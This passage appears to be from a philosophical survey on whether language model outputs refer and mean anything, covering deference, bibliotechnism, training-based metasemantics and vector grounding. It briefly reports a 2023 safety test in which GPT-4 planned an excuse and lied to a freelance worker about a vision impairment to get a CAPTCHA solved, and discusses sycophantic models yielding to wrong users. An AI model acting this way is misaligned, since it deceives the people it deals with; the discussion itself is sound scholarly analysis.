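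### Thick intentions, thin intentions and children

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but reject what they call weak deference. This is the claim that a word has its conventional meaning whenever its user acquired it by interacting with a community that has a history of using it that way. They point out that Kripke was an externalist and still required an intention.

Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated the objection and distinguished a thick version from a thin one. On the thick version, a speaker's word refers to something only if she intends it to refer to whatever fits her main beliefs about that thing. This is wrong, because in their example Luke refers to Peano even though his one substantive belief about Peano is really true of Gödel. On the thin version, she only has to intend the word to refer to whatever its history in her community determines. Even this would be too demanding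 if she had to think about reference and communities, because young children use names successfully and may be unable to talk coherently about either. That leaves an implicit intention to go along with how others use the word, which Luke has and ants lack. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have it, but they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

The comparison with children shows that a speaker need not be able to describe her intention, but it gives little reason to think that a model has one. A small child who can't explain what a name is will still look where her mother is pointing, ask what things are called and protest when people misunderstand her. This is evidence that she is trying to use words as other people do. A text-only model learns its words without doing any of these things, though a chatbot can ask a user what a word means.

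Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a general intention to go along with others couldn't select one of the two kinds of bat. That's right, but it doesn't matter much for a name like "Peano". For such names, they describe deference in terms of how a mind is organized. Someone who reads an article about Peano acquires a concept from it. This concept combines with her other concepts and leads her to say "Peano" when she wants to express thoughts about him. If she later gave the name to her aardvark, she would need a second concept to explain her new use of the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that models can't have anything like this, but researchers could test that claim by looking for two separate states in a network. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar view held by the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who thinks that researchers should study models' representations, and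 not only use thought experiments, to decide whether models have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also consider an internalist alternative, on which a word's meaning is its conceptual role, the pattern of inferences that links it to other words. A model's use of "and" might follow the right pattern, in which accepting two sentences allows one to join them with "and", and accepting the joined sentence allows one to accept each part. But an AND-gate, an electrical component that is on only when both its inputs are on, has the same structure and need not represent conjunction. They conclude that the pattern gives "and" its meaning only if the sentences it connects already have content.

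### Butlin: what the system is for

Butlin (2021), in an argument that Mandelkern and Linzen also mention, distinguishes chatbots from plain language models by what each is for. His example is a medical chatbot that asks about symptoms and recommends treatment. To do this well, it has to keep track of things like a red patch on the user's calf, and its advice is likely to be wrong if it is mistaken about the patch. By contrast, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, only had to continue texts. It might correctly answer that Richard I was king of England before John, but Butlin thinks this shows only that it represents sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" as common.

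Butlin's standard is stricter than Mandelkern and Linzen's because he asks what it takes to have the concepts needed for understanding language. He still thinks a chatbot could have the concept of a rash without ever having itched. If its job is to find out about users' skin, it can share their concept by using their words and deferring to people who know more. His verdict on plain language models now applies to few of the systems people talk to, since developers usually train a model further before releasing it as an assistant. Whether that training gives the model's internal states the function of tracking things outside it is a separate dispute.

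Butlin's account therefore relies on a system's job and its disposition to defer, instead of a special intention that accompanies each word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to show that a system could have both and still lack what reference requires.

### Why meaningless outputs would seem meaningful

People ask chatbots questions and learn from the answers, which is odd if the answers mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by "ersatz meaning": a reader treats the output as though a competent speaker had written it, and so gives it a meaning it doesn't have. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. In their view, nothing determines whether the answer is about the animal or the piece of sports equipment. But the reader will assume it is about the animal, because otherwise it wouldn't answer the question and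 would be obviously false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think readers should choose the interpretation they can expect to learn the most from.

They accept that people can gain knowledge in this way, but it can't be knowledge by testimony, since nobody has asserted anything. They leave open what justifies readers in relying on the outputs. Their account also has some trouble explaining errors. If a reader picks the most useful interpretation, it isn't clear why she should ever interpret an answer as false, yet people often say that a chatbot got a date wrong. Perhaps readers also pretend that the imagined speaker makes mistakes.

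Jessica Pepp, a philosopher at Uppsala University, disagrees that the meaning is an illusion. Her position is stated in the title of Pepp (2025), *Reference without intentions in large language models*. She explains the background in the abstract of a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, using the philosopher David Kaplan's distinction between two views of where words get their meaning. On subjectivist semantics, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of the person who produces them. On consumerist semantics, they get it from the language, whatever the person using them believes or intends. Pepp thinks that human language has meaning in both ways and that a model's output has it only in the second. She thinks people who call the meaning an illusion have looked only for the first.

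Pepp's distinction fits what people say about ordinary slips. Someone who mixes up two words has said something she didn't intend, and her listeners can tell her what it was. But consumerist semantics needs an account of what makes a string of marks English, because the ants' trail looks like English too. If it takes an intention to speak English, then Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right. The natural alternative is to appeal to the marks' history, since the model got its words from English texts and the ants didn't. Consumerist semantics also leaves "bat" with both of its meanings until something in the surrounding text or in the model determines which one applies.

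### Models as libraries

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask how far one can get by treating models as having no beliefs, desires or intentions. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", her word refers to the poet, and so does the same word in a later printing or a photocopy. They call her reference basic and the copies' reference derivative. If a loose page blows into a broken photocopier that happens to be running, the copies still refer to Shakespeare, even though nobody intended to make them.

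The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have already said. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of the idea bibliotechnism, and it implies that a model's words can refer only derivatively. An obvious difficulty is that models, unlike libraries, produce sentences that nobody has written before.

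Lederman and Mahowald deal with this difficulty by considering simpler programs. One copies single words at random from its texts. Each word refers, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the string as a whole means nothing, because nothing in the process connected the words. Another program takes a sentence and replaces the name in it with a random name. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new, false and meaningful, since the program reliably keeps the structure of the original. Grammar alone isn't enough to make a sentence meaningful, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but nonsense. They suggest that language models preserve intelligibility, in that a model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would very probably produce gibberish.

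Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistical patterns that happen to accompany intelligibility. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If English* texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would have the same connections and outputs as a model trained on English.

The example shows that training isn't sensitive to what the words mean. But Lederman and Mahowald claim that training is sensitive to whether the text is intelligible, and speakers of English* would find the second model's outputs intelligible. A photocopier doesn't respond to meaning either, only to ink. As Lederman and Mahowald say, this doesn't matter as long as the machine reliably produces words when given words.

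### Naming something that no text has named

Lederman and Mahowald think new names are a harder problem for bibliotechnism than new sentences. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them under that name without revealing who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet for the rights of the third estate, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Presumably no training text uses the name for him, so it can't have inherited that reference from one.

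Robespierre already had a name, but Lederman and Mahowald also describe a task in which neither the name nor the thing exists beforehand. The model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. Suppose a user asks for a castle, and the model draws one with three towers and calls the one with the crooked roof "Tolvane". The user asks what stands to the left of Tolvane, and the model correctly answers that the gate does. If "Tolvane" refers to the tower, earlier uses of the word can't be the reason, because the tower didn't exist until the model drew it.

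A bibliotechnist might say that a description fixes the reference of a name the model introduces, as when Leverrier introduced "Neptune" as the name of whatever caused certain disturbances. The model has inherited every word in "the tower with the crooked roof". But the description only picks out a tower and doesn't give it a name. Leverrier made "Neptune" a name by deciding to call the planet that, and if the model can't decide anything, someone else must have decided what to call the tower.

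Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might give a model's words their reference. One is the people who scored the model's answers during training, but Lederman and Mahowald suspect that a model without that stage could also use names to refer to things. Another is the model's makers. A very precise thermometer can indicate a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes a similar view, denying that a model's names connect to human chains of communication and explaining their reference by the intentions behind the design. Lederman and Mahowald object that if one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd for only the chatbot's names to refer.

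The other two groups are users and readers. The user who asked for the names may have intended "Tolvane" to apply to whatever the model used it for. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a program generating random prompts might produce the same request by chance, and they think the model's names would still refer. They consider readers the most promising option. But a reader could understand the same marks if the wind had made them in the sand, so anyone who chooses this option has to explain why the wind's marks mean nothing.

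Users are a better source of the intentions that names need than Lederman and Mahowald allow. Their objection depends on a judgment about the random prompt that anyone who thinks names need intentions will probably not share. In the ordinary case, the user has agreed in advance to accept whatever names the model produces. Similarly, parents who can't agree might draw their baby's name from a hat, and the name they draw is the baby's name even though a hat has no intentions. This explains how "Tolvane" could become the tower's name, but not how the model goes on to use the name correctly in later answers.

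Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest explanation may be that the model itself intends the name to apply to the tower. Interpretationists in the philosophy of mind hold that having an intention, a belief or a desire is just behaving in ways that such a state would explain well. The explanation has to be simple and to predict what the system would do in many circumstances. Saying that someone wants coffee predicts her behavior well and is far simpler than describing her cells, but saying that an apple wants to reach the ground predicts less than gravity does. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim that interpretationism is true, but they argue that anyone who gives it some credence should become more confident that models have intentions. They also note that rabbits and possibly even fish have intentions.

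However, people are quick to see intentions where there are none. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) mention the Heider-Simmel animation, in which viewers saw pursuit and fear in moving triangles and circles. They warn that more fluent dialogue might strengthen this tendency without justifying it. An interpretationist can answer that an explanation that appeals to intentions should be judged by how well it predicts, regardless of how natural it feels.

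Researchers could test how well the supposed intention predicts the model's behavior in the case of Marion Starlight. It isn't certain that the model was describing one person throughout, because the best-known pamphlet for the third estate was by the Abbé Sieyès, who outlived Robespierre by four decades. Researchers could have the model continue from the end of its description a hundred times, asking each time who Marion Starlight was. If it always named Robespierre, the supposed intention would predict its behavior well. If it named Robespierre sixty times and other revolutionaries forty times, there would be little reason to say that it had picked anyone. Many newer models also write working notes before they answer. If a model writes in its notes that "Marion Starlight" will stand for Robespierre, the new name could get its reference from the name "Robespierre", though this wouldn't help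 with Tolvane, which had no earlier name.

Bibliotechnists can also deny that "Tolvane" refers to anything until a person adopts it. Lederman and Mahowald object that this treats apparently meaningful text as meaningless. This seems a minor problem, though, if users normally adopt such names as soon as they read them.

### Telling deference from compliance

Millière and Buckner have called for sustained experiments on whether models can meet the conditions that Putnam and Kripke set for deferring to other speakers. For a word like "water", Putnam requires the speaker to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff that others use the word to refer to. Philosophers on both sides still argue mainly from invented cases and single outputs, and Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that establishing how reliably models handle new names would take much more work.

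Millière and Buckner discuss one case in which a model seems to have an intention. In a safety test that OpenAI reported in 2023, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its private notes that it should make up an excuse, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. Millière and Buckner treat this as an anecdote and ask for controlled studies. Intending to deceive someone is also different from intending to defer to other people's use of a word, although it would be strange if a system could intend the first but not the second.

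The most familiar sign of deference in chatbots is that they accept corrections, as Burge's arthritis patient does. But they also tend to give way to users who are wrong, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Accepting a correction is evidence of deference only to the extent that a deferential model would be more likely to do it than a merely compliant one. Suppose a model accepted 95 out of 100 corrections that were right and 90 out of 100 that were wrong. Since it accepted almost any correction, we could infer very little about why it accepted a particular one.

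If the model accepted 95 true corrections and only 5 false ones, it wouldn't be merely compliant, but it still might not be deferring. It was trained on a lot of text about arthritis and may have recognized which corrections were true. A better test would use a word that can't have appeared in its training data. Researchers could invent a mineral called "tarnite" and give the model some documents in which mineralogists use the name without explaining how they identify the mineral. The model would then read descriptions of green stones, judge which stones are tarnite, and record its judgments in writing.

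The researchers would next test whether the model defers to expertise or gives in to pressure. Somewhere in a long file, a mineralogist has written in a note that stones containing copper are not tarnite. A user who admits to knowing nothing about minerals keeps insisting that they are. A compliant model will side with the user, while one that defers to experts will side with the mineralogist, even though nobody in the conversation is pressing it to. In half the trials, the mineralogist and the user would swap opinions, so the model couldn't succeed by guessing which answer sounds more like real mineralogy.

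The record would provide a further test. Someone who defers to the mineralogist will conclude that the earlier entries for stones containing copper were mistakes and correct them. Someone who treats the note as a new rule for using the word can leave those entries alone, since they were true in the old sense. The researchers could later give the model a task that depends on the record, without mentioning the note, and see whether it still relies on those entries.

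Kripke's aardvark suggests a control. In some trials, the user would say that for the rest of the conversation "tarnite" will also apply to stones containing copper. The model should follow the user, but it shouldn't conclude that the mineralogists were wrong, because they were using the word in its original sense. A model that treated this announcement like the mineralogist's note would fail to distinguish a new use of a word from a correction about the old one.

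A model that passed would have the disposition that Butlin asks for, and a good claim to Mandelkern and Linzen's implicit intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that it had only learned to imitate people who defer. To answer them, researchers would have to find separate states in the network for the mineralogists' word and the user's, and show that changing one of them changes how the model uses the word. A failure would count against Butlin's view but not against Koch's, since he thinks that pretraining passes reference on whatever the model does in later conversation. Failure would still matter in practice, because if a compliant system were told to prevent harm, a persistent user could change what it treated as harm without giving it any reason to think that the word applied differently.

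## The view that training fixes what a system's outputs are about

A language model takes its words from people who already used them to refer to things, but many AI systems don't output words. The system that rated Lucie's credit at 550 calculated the number from her records rather than picking it up from an earlier speaker. If the number is about her credit, something other than a causal chain of uses must explain why. Cappelen and Dever look for the explanation in how people trained the system.

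### Externalism without the human peculiarities

Cappelen and Dever hold that externalism is the right kind of theory for AI, but that philosophers have built human peculiarities into the existing versions. They want to restate those versions more abstractly, and they call the result de-anthropocentrized externalism.

One reason to accept externalism here is that the network's wiring didn't explain why Lucie's 550 was about credit. *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, Mścisławski's review of the book, describes the book's subject as the difficult issue of interpreting the results that AI provides. Interpreting those results is a different task from tracing how a network calculated them.

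A variation on Twin Earth supports the same conclusion. Suppose a hospital trains a network of the same design to predict which patients will fall ill again, and its records happen to contain the same columns of numbers as the bank's. The bank's columns list incomes and debts, while the hospital's list ages and blood counts. The two networks could end up identical in every connection and print 550 for the same row of numbers. Yet one 550 would be about credit and the other about illness, and nothing inside either network could explain the difference.

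The specifically human features of Kripke's account include the decision that introduces a name and the intentions that pass it on. To make the account more abstract, one would ask what the decision and intentions achieve, and whether something in an AI system achieves the same. Koch used this method when he treated training as a substitute for intention.

The method depends on distinguishing what is essential to reference from what is peculiar to humans. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that intentions are essential, and that Cappelen and Dever are therefore wrong to leave them out. A restated theory should at least still imply that the ants' trail is about nobody. Otherwise it is too abstract to be a theory of reference.

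### How scoring could replace a first naming

Cappelen and Dever call the bank's system SmartCredit and ask why one of its outputs should mean that an applicant is high risk. Developers train such a system on the records of many past applicants, each with a label such as "high risk" or "low risk". The network takes in a record and outputs a probability that the applicant is high risk. A formula called a scoring rule then turns the gap between that probability and the label into a penalty. The training procedure adjusts the network's connections to lower the penalty and repeats the process with other records.

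Cappelen and Dever propose that scoring SmartCredit's output against labeled cases fixes what the output is about, as a baptism does for a name. A baptism connects a name to an object, so that later uses of the name can be right or wrong about that object. Nobody baptizes SmartCredit's output, and SmartCredit has no intentions about how to use it, but scoring connects the output to a group of labeled people, and the adjustments shape the output to fit them. On this proposal, the output means "high risk" because people trained SmartCredit by scoring it on who was high risk.

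On this proposal, SmartCredit can be wrong about Lucie. Its output got its meaning from the training records before she applied, and she wasn't in them. If she is a reliable borrower, the system's output about her is false, just as Luke's statement about Peano was.

Scoring alone can't be enough, though. Suppose a fault stops training from changing any connections, so the network's outputs stay random even after developers score them ten thousand times. It would be strange to say these random numbers were about credit. The scoring must have affected the outputs, as it did for SmartCredit. This condition also excludes the ants, since nobody's corrections shaped their trail.

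### Wrong labels and invented borrowers

Training data is rarely clean, so a theory of anchoring by scoring needs to explain what happens when the labels are wrong. Suppose a clerk labeled 10,000 records and got 200 of them wrong. The people he labeled "high risk" are not all high risk, so they share a more complicated property, such as either being high risk or having been labeled late on a Friday when the clerk was tired.

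Developers may also invent training cases, for instance when they have too few records of some kind of borrower. An invented borrower has an income and debts on paper, but no real person exists who could miss a payment. Kripke's causal chains normally lead back to a real person or thing, while the chain here leads back to a made-up form.

Cappelen and Dever consider two theories of what the labels contribute to an output's meaning. On the shared-property theory, the output means whatever property the cases with a given label have in common. On the intended-property theory, it means the property the labeler was trying to mark. The clerk's mistakes are a problem for the shared-property theory, because the cases he labeled "high risk" don't all have the property of being high risk. The intended-property theory allows for these mistakes, since he was trying to mark high-risk people even when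 he failed. It also fits invented cases better, because whoever made up the borrower can intend him as an example of high risk.

A defender of the shared-property theory could ignore occasional mistakes and say that the output is about whatever most of the cases share. But any group of cases shares many properties. For example, everyone the clerk labeled "high risk" also applied to this bank and has a record in its files. This is the same problem as Ostertag's puzzle about water and oxygen, but it is harder to solve here because SmartCredit's output, unlike the word "water", has no earlier human use to determine which property is the right one. The labeler's own concept of high risk might determine it instead.

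The intended-property theory also has problems. A bank's database might produce the labels automatically by marking everyone who missed three payments, with no labeler to intend anything. Somebody presumably chose that rule because missed payments seemed a good sign of risk, and the theory could appeal to that person's intention. Another problem is that if many people label the data, they may intend different things. Labelers would probably agree fairly well about missed payments but much less about which of a chatbot's answers are harmful.

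The two theories also give different results when the mistakes are systematic. Suppose the clerk labeled everyone from one neighborhood "high risk" and everyone else "low risk", and SmartCredit learned to do the same. Lucie lives in that neighborhood and has always paid her debts. SmartCredit's output about her is false on the intended-property theory, but on the shared-property theory it means something like "lives in that neighborhood", so it is true. She has a complaint on either theory, but on the second it is only that the bank treats a statement about where she lives as a credit rating.

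### The choice of scoring rule

Developers have to choose how to penalize a wrong answer, and Cappelen and Dever think that this choice could also affect what the output means. They compare two common scoring rules. The Brier rule squares the difference between the network's probability for each label and the correct value (1 for the true label, 0 for the other), then adds the squares. With two labels, if the network gives the true label a probability of *p*, the penalty is

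(1 − *p*)² + (0 − (1 − *p*))² = 2(1 − *p*)².

The logarithmic rule sets the penalty at −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. Suppose an applicant is high risk and the network gives this a probability of 0.01. The Brier penalty is 1.9602 and the log penalty, in base 10, is 2. If the network gives a probability of 0.001 instead, the Brier penalty rises only to 1.996, while the log penalty rises to 3. (Cappelen and Dever's printed Brier formula has only one term per case, which would halve these Brier figures, but their worked figures use both terms.) The Brier penalty never exceeds 2, but the log penalty has no upper limit, so a single very confident mistake can outweigh many smaller ones.

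Cappelen and Dever argue that the choice of rule could determine whether an output means "high risk" or a disjunctive property (one defined with an "or") involving bitcoin speculators. This could happen, for example, if an output means whichever candidate property gives its probabilities the lowest total penalty. Take the candidates "high risk" and "high risk or a bitcoin speculator", which differ only in whether they apply to speculators who are not high risk. Suppose there are five such speculators, and SmartCredit gives four of them a probability of 0.8. The table shows the total penalty for all five, depending on whether SmartCredit gives the fifth 0.01 or 0.001.

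| Scoring rule | Candidate meaning | Last speculator given 0.01 | Last speculator given 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | High risk | 5.12 | 5.12 |
| Brier | High risk or a bitcoin speculator | 2.28 | 2.32 |
| Log | High risk | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Log | High risk or a bitcoin speculator | 2.39 | 3.39 |

All other applicants add the same amount to both candidates' scores, so they don't affect which candidate fits better. By the Brier rule, the disjunctive property fits better whichever probability the last speculator gets. By the log rule, it fits better if he gets 0.01, but "high risk" fits better if he gets 0.001. Under the log rule, then, changing his probability from 0.01 to 0.001 would change what SmartCredit's output means when it rates Lucie.

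Perhaps the rule that counts is the one the developers used, since it shaped the network. This is less arbitrary than choosing a rule afterwards. But developers may pick a rule because it makes training run smoothly, and they may test the finished system with a different one. It is hard to believe that such a choice determines whether Lucie's rating is about credit alone or partly about bitcoin.

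One could also rule out disjunctive properties from the start. The philosopher David Lewis thought that words refer more easily to natural properties than to artificially assembled ones, which would explain why "water" doesn't mean "H2O or XYZ". But "high risk" isn't a very natural property either, because it depends on what a bank is willing to lose. Lewis's idea therefore helps less with credit than with water.

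### Choosing the theory that teaches the interpreter most

Cappelen and Dever choose between such theories using an idea from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who holds that the right interpretation of a person is the one that maximizes her knowledge. An older principle of charity favors the interpretation that makes most of her beliefs true. The two principles can favor different interpretations when someone makes a guess. Suppose a man sees a woman across a room and decides from her shoes that she is a dentist from Leeds. He is wrong about her, but there is a dentist from Leeds upstairs. The older principle gives some reason to say that he was thinking about the woman upstairs, since that would make his belief true. Williamson's principle gives no such reason, because the man knows nothing about her even if his guess fits her.

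Cappelen and Dever apply the principle to the interpreter rather than the system. SmartCredit may not know anything, but a loan officer can learn from its outputs. They suggest that the right metasemantic theory for an AI system is the one that gives interpreters the most knowledge when they use it to interpret the system's outputs. In a follow-up, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), they discuss this choice of theory for systems less like us.

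The principle gives a sensible result for the tired clerk. If SmartCredit learned mostly from the labels he got right, a loan officer who takes its output to mean "high risk" will learn a good deal about who is likely to repay. She would learn less useful information if she took it to mean "high risk or a late Friday case".

The principle gives a worse result in the case of the clerk who labeled people by neighborhood. SmartCredit's outputs are then an excellent guide to where people live but a poor one to whether they repay. If interpreters would learn more by taking the outputs to be about neighborhoods, the principle seems to imply that they are about neighborhoods and that SmartCredit is accurate. Any system that reliably tracked the wrong thing would count as accurate in the same way. Cappelen and Dever can reply that the principle selects a general theory of content rather than a separate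 meaning for each system. The theory that lets people learn the most across many systems could still imply that SmartCredit is wrong about Lucie.

How much an interpreter can learn also depends on what she wants to find out. A loan officer wants to know who will repay, while a regulator investigating discrimination may want to know how the bank's clerks used to treat people. SmartCredit's output might be good evidence on both questions. Cappelen and Dever accept that content can vary with the interpreter's aims, so the same output might mean one thing to the loan officer and another to the regulator.

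This seems to confuse what people can learn from something with what it is about. A historian might use the handwriting and spelling in old tax returns to estimate how many taxpayers were well educated, but the returns would still be about income. If their meaning changed with her research interests, a taxpayer's lie about his income would, for her, not be a lie. The regulator can likewise learn about the clerks from SmartCredit's output even if the output is only about credit.

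Cappelen and Dever have a partial defense, because interests help to choose among theories, and on every theory they consider, what an output means depends mostly on the system's training history. Nobody's interests could make SmartCredit's output mean that it will rain tomorrow, because nobody scored the system on the weather. The problem is therefore more serious the more meanings the training history leaves open, and the difficulties over labels and scoring rules suggest that it may leave quite a few. That would be a serious weakness if the concept were "harm" in a safety instruction, since the company that sells a system and the people it affects may want to know different things about it.

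Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of ersatz meaning also relies on what readers can learn, but it has trouble accounting for errors because readers choose a meaning for each answer. If Cappelen and Dever's principle selects only a general theory, a reader can't explain away an error by switching to a more convenient meaning. Their principle loses part of this advantage if the theory it selects can vary with each interpreter's aims.

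### Evidence without content

A sceptic may think that we don't need to explain what a system's outputs are about. We can use tree rings as evidence of a tree's age without asking what makes them mean it, and a bank could treat SmartCredit's outputs in the same way. If a third of past applicants with a score below 600 failed to repay, a score of 550 is a reason to turn Lucie down, whether or not the score is about anything. On this view, the outputs are useful evidence but have no content, and only the bank says that Lucie is a bad risk.

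Cappelen and Dever reply with the example of adversarial images, which are pictures altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. Suppose a network reports a stop sign in an altered picture of an empty road. People naturally say that it made a mistake. But if its output is only evidence of whatever usually produces it, we could equally say that it detects "a stop sign or a suitably altered picture" and got this picture right. To say that it was wrong, we need a reason to call it a stop-sign detector. Its training could supply that reason, because people scored it on detecting stop signs.

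Tree rings don't raise this problem. If a tree grows two rings in one year because of odd weather, someone who counts them may get its age wrong, but the tree hasn't made a mistake. If the stop-sign network really makes mistakes, it differs from the tree in a way the sceptic has to explain.

The sceptic can explain this failure by the network's purpose. A leaking umbrella fails to do what its makers designed it to do, but it has no content that could be true or false. In the same way, a detector that responds to an empty road can be faulty even if its output isn't about the road. So adversarial images show that a network can fail by a standard that its own behavior doesn't set, but they don't show that the standard is truth.

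A detector still differs from an umbrella in that other systems can use its output as information. In a self-driving car, for example, another component can combine the detector's report with the car's speed to decide when to brake. Since the car uses the report as information about the road, it makes sense to ask whether the report is true. But people can also use tree rings or dark clouds as information, so use by itself doesn't create content. The case for content seems strongest where people have both trained a system to produce a certain output and built something else that relies on it.

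Nikhil Mahant's review of Cappelen and Dever for the *Philosophical Quarterly* helps explain why the reply to the sceptic is limited. According to Mahant, Cappelen and Dever start from the premise that AI outputs have the contents they seem to have, and ask how the outputs get those contents. Someone who rejects the premise will think there is nothing for the theory to explain. Mahant also describes the book as making "high-level, framework observations" about how a theory of AI content should proceed. This seems a fair description of the account of SmartCredit, which leaves a further principle to determine the theory of labels and the scoring rule.

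### From credit scores to chatbots

A language model's pretraining also scores outputs against labeled cases, with the next token as the label and usually a log penalty. If this scoring fixes what the outputs are about, as it does for SmartCredit, then they are about text, which people who use chatbots would not expect. Suppose a model reads "The biopsy showed" and gives "cancer" a probability of 0.3 as the next word. Training scored the model on what came next in texts, not on what was wrong with patients, so the 0.3 would be about the text. Butlin similarly concluded that GPT-3 represented only how common certain sentences are.

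Even if a model's probabilities are about text, the word "cancer" in its answer may still refer to the disease. Someone who restores a damaged letter and guesses that the missing word is "cancer" is guessing about the letter, but the word she writes in the gap refers to the disease, and her guess didn't give it that reference. Similarly, scoring could explain what a model's probabilities are about, while Koch's account explains what its words refer to. For language models, then, Cappelen and Dever's treatment of SmartCredit would supplement the inheritance view without replacing it.

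Scoring matters more in the later stages of training, when people or other programs score whole answers. Developers may intend the scores to mark answers that are true and helpful, but the high-scoring answers may also share something else, such as a confident tone that raters like. If a model ends up flattering its users, the intended-property theory implies that it is failing to do what the scores stood for, while on the shared-property theory it may be succeeding at this.

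*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* relies even more on the designers' purpose. It uses a model's proper function, a term from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, to explain how the model's outputs can be true or false. Here the function is what the designers intended the model to do, which is to produce true sentences that answer people's questions. False answers are then easy to explain as failures. But pretraining doesn't reward truth as such. A model that correctly predicts the next word of a conspiracy theorist's essay gets a low penalty even though the sentence is false. The designers' purpose and the scoring normally pick out the same property in SmartCredit's case, but they can differ for a language model, so a theory that relies on training needs to specify which one determines what the outputs are about.

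The training and inheritance accounts could also conflict within a single system. Suppose the bank replaces SmartCredit with a language model and trains it further on the labels of the clerk who judged applicants by neighborhood. The model then writes "This applicant is high risk" about Lucie. The phrase comes from English speakers who used it for people unlikely to repay, so on the inheritance view the sentence is false. On the shared-property theory, the clerk's labels have given the model's phrase a new meaning, and the sentence is true.

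Inheritance gives the better answer here. Lucie and the loan officer will both read the sentence as English, and neither has heard of a special sense in which "high risk" means living in a certain neighborhood. Cappelen and Dever's own principle may favor the same answer, since readers would gain very little knowledge if every round of extra training gave familiar words a secret meaning. If the bank announced that "high risk" in its letters meant a score below 600, the phrase would have that technical sense because of the announcement, whether or not anyone retrained the model.

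## What a model's internal states are about: history, function or structure

When the bank's language model writes "This applicant is high risk", Lucie and the loan officer both read the sentence as English. But the numbers that pass through the network while it produces the sentence don't belong to any language, and no speaker passed them on to the model. If some of them are about risk, or about Lucie, their content must come from something else, perhaps the texts that shaped them, the function they acquired in training, or their relations to the network's other states.

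### How researchers look for a representation

At each stage of processing, a language model has a vector for every token in its input. The vector usually contains thousands of numbers, which are the activations of the network's units. One can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Training makes the arrows for related words point in similar directions. In an illustration from Millière and Buckner, "age" ends up close to "epoch" and far from "coffee". Closeness is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is near 1 when they point in almost the same direction.

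A representation in a network is often a direction in this space rather than the activity of one unit. In Word2Vec, a 2013 system that learned word vectors from text, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". The direction from "man" to "woman" marks a distinction that many pairs of words share.

To find a direction, researchers use a probe, a small separate program that tries to read some fact off the activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model represents how far north cities are. They give it the names of 1,000 cities, record the vector for each, and fit the probe on 800 of them. To keep the numbers small, imagine that each vector has only two activations, that "Rome" produces (3, 1), and that the probe has learned the weights (12, 6). It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the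 results:

12 × 3 + 6 × 1 = 42,

which is about Rome's latitude. If the probe also does well on the 200 cities it wasn't fitted to, the activations carry information about latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark make a claim of this kind in the title of their 2024 paper, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, which Søgaard cites as support for the view that models develop world models, meaning organized pictures of how things are related.

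A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. A dentist can estimate a man's age from his teeth, but the man doesn't use his teeth to keep track of his age. Researchers therefore also intervene by changing the activations and seeing what happens to the output. Adding a tenth of the probe's weights to Rome's activations gives (4.2, 1.6), which the probe converts to 60, the latitude of Oslo. If the network then starts writing about Rome's long, dark winters, the direction of the probe's weights probably affects what it writes about cities. If nothing changes, the network may not use the information the probe found.

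The best-known interventions involve Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs by flipping them. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network only to predict the next move in transcripts of games, without providing the rules or a board. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how the network developed internal states that encoded the current position. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then identified directions that marked a square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The transcript had not changed, so the change in the activations must have produced the new predictions.

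This is much better evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the state has a causal effect. But it doesn't explain why the state is about a board rather than just a useful summary of the transcript.

### The vector grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised an older version of this question in 1990. He described someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry would lead only to other entries, never to the things the words stand for. Harnad thought the symbols in the AI programs of the time were in the same position, with no meaning apart from how people interpreted them. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same question about the vectors in a language model, and call it the vector grounding problem.

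"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five things that researchers call grounding. Sensorimotor grounding connects a system's representation of dogs to stored sights and sounds. Relational grounding connects it to other representations, such as those for "pet" and "furry". Communicative grounding is what two speakers do when they make sure they mean the same thing by "dog". Epistemic grounding connects the word to a stock of information about dogs. Referential grounding connects the representation to dogs themselves.

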